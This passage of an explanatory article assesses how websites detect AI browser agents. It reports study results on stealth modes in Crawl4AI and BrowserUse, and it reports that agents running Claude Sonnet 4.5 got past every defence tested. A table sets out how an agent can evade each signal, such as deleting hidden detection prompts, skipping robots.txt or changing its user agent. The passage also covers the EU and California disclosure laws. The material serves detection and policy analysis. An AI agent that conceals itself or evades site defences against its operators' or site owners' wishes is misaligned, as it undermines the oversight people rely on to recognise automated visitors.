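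Stealth modes are meant to make agents look human, but they often made them look less human. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported a notification permission of "default", which is not one of the standard values, and sent false information that it had arrived from other websites. BrowserUse's stealth mode stopped using home internet connections, and 98% of its visits came from addresses with a reputation for abuse. Both agents passed Google's reCAPTCHA in normal mode and failed it in stealth mode. However, Crawl4AI's stealth mode got past one Cloudflare defence that had stopped the normal version.

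The 99.3% figure is much weaker evidence about the open web. All the human visits came from the researchers themselves, on two Linux machines with Chrome or Firefox. The classifier learned what those machines looked like, and its test visits came from the same machines. Each test had about 274 visits, so 99.3% means roughly two mistakes per run. A real website has visitors with old phones, privacy extensions and screen readers, and the study didn't measure how often the classifier would mistake them for agents. Even if the error rate stayed at 0.7%, a site with 100,000 human visitors a day could misclassify 700 of them.

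Agents also change quickly. Several behaved differently by the end of the four-month study, so a website would have to keep retraining its classifier. Existing defences may not stop an agent even if the website recognises it. When running Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defence in the study, including two combinations of several defences.

### How these signals compare with detection prompts

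| Signal | Who must cooperate | How an agent can evade it | Privacy | Risk of mistaking a person for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection prompt | The model, by obeying | Ignore or delete the hidden text | Reveals little beyond the requested phrase | Low with a random phrase, higher if people can find or hear the text |
| robots.txt | The agent's operator | Don't check the file | Collects nothing | None, because it identifies nobody |
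| Declared user agent | The agent's operator | Change one line | Reveals the browser or program | Low, unless a person's browser sends an unusual name |
| Signed request | The agent's operator | Leave off the signature | Identifies the company, or the user if keys are personal | Very low, unless someone misuses a key |
| Fingerprint | Nobody | Imitate a normal browser consistently in every layer | Collects details that can also track people | Unknown for the general public |

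Signed requests are the best option for agents whose operators are willing to identify them. They are hard to forge, reveal little about the user, and still work when the model has learned to ignore instructions from third parties. If an operator wants to hide its agent, the only methods in the table that work without the operator's consent are fingerprints and detection prompts. Fingerprints are harder to evade because the agent has to get many details right at once. But the website must fingerprint every human visitor too, and the same details can identify a person's device on later visits even if the person has deleted all cookies.

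Unlike network signals, a detection prompt can also travel with a document. When a reviewer downloads a paper and uploads it to a chatbot, the conference can see only that a person downloaded a PDF, because the upload goes to the chatbot company. The reviewer then submits the review from an ordinary browser, so there is no agent to sign the request and no unusual fingerprint. The same is true when a student pastes an assignment into a chatbot and copies out the answer. Network signals can help only when the agent visits the website, for instance to submit a job application.

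### Disclosure laws

At least two laws require some AI systems to disclose what they are, but neither was written with form-filling agents in mind. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies from 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule exempts cases where this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, and some systems used in law enforcement.

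An agent that chats with a shop's human support staff seems to fall under this rule. It is less clear whether an agent "interacts directly" with anyone when it submits a form that a person may read later or not at all. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, so the article doesn't require the user to tick a box.

California's bot disclosure law, enacted in 2018, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive that person in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law could cover an agent that poses as a satisfied customer to sell a product, but it would not normally cover one that joins a forum for its user.

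Both laws protect people who might mistake a machine for a person. Neither requires an agent to identify itself to a web server, so signing requests is voluntary under both.
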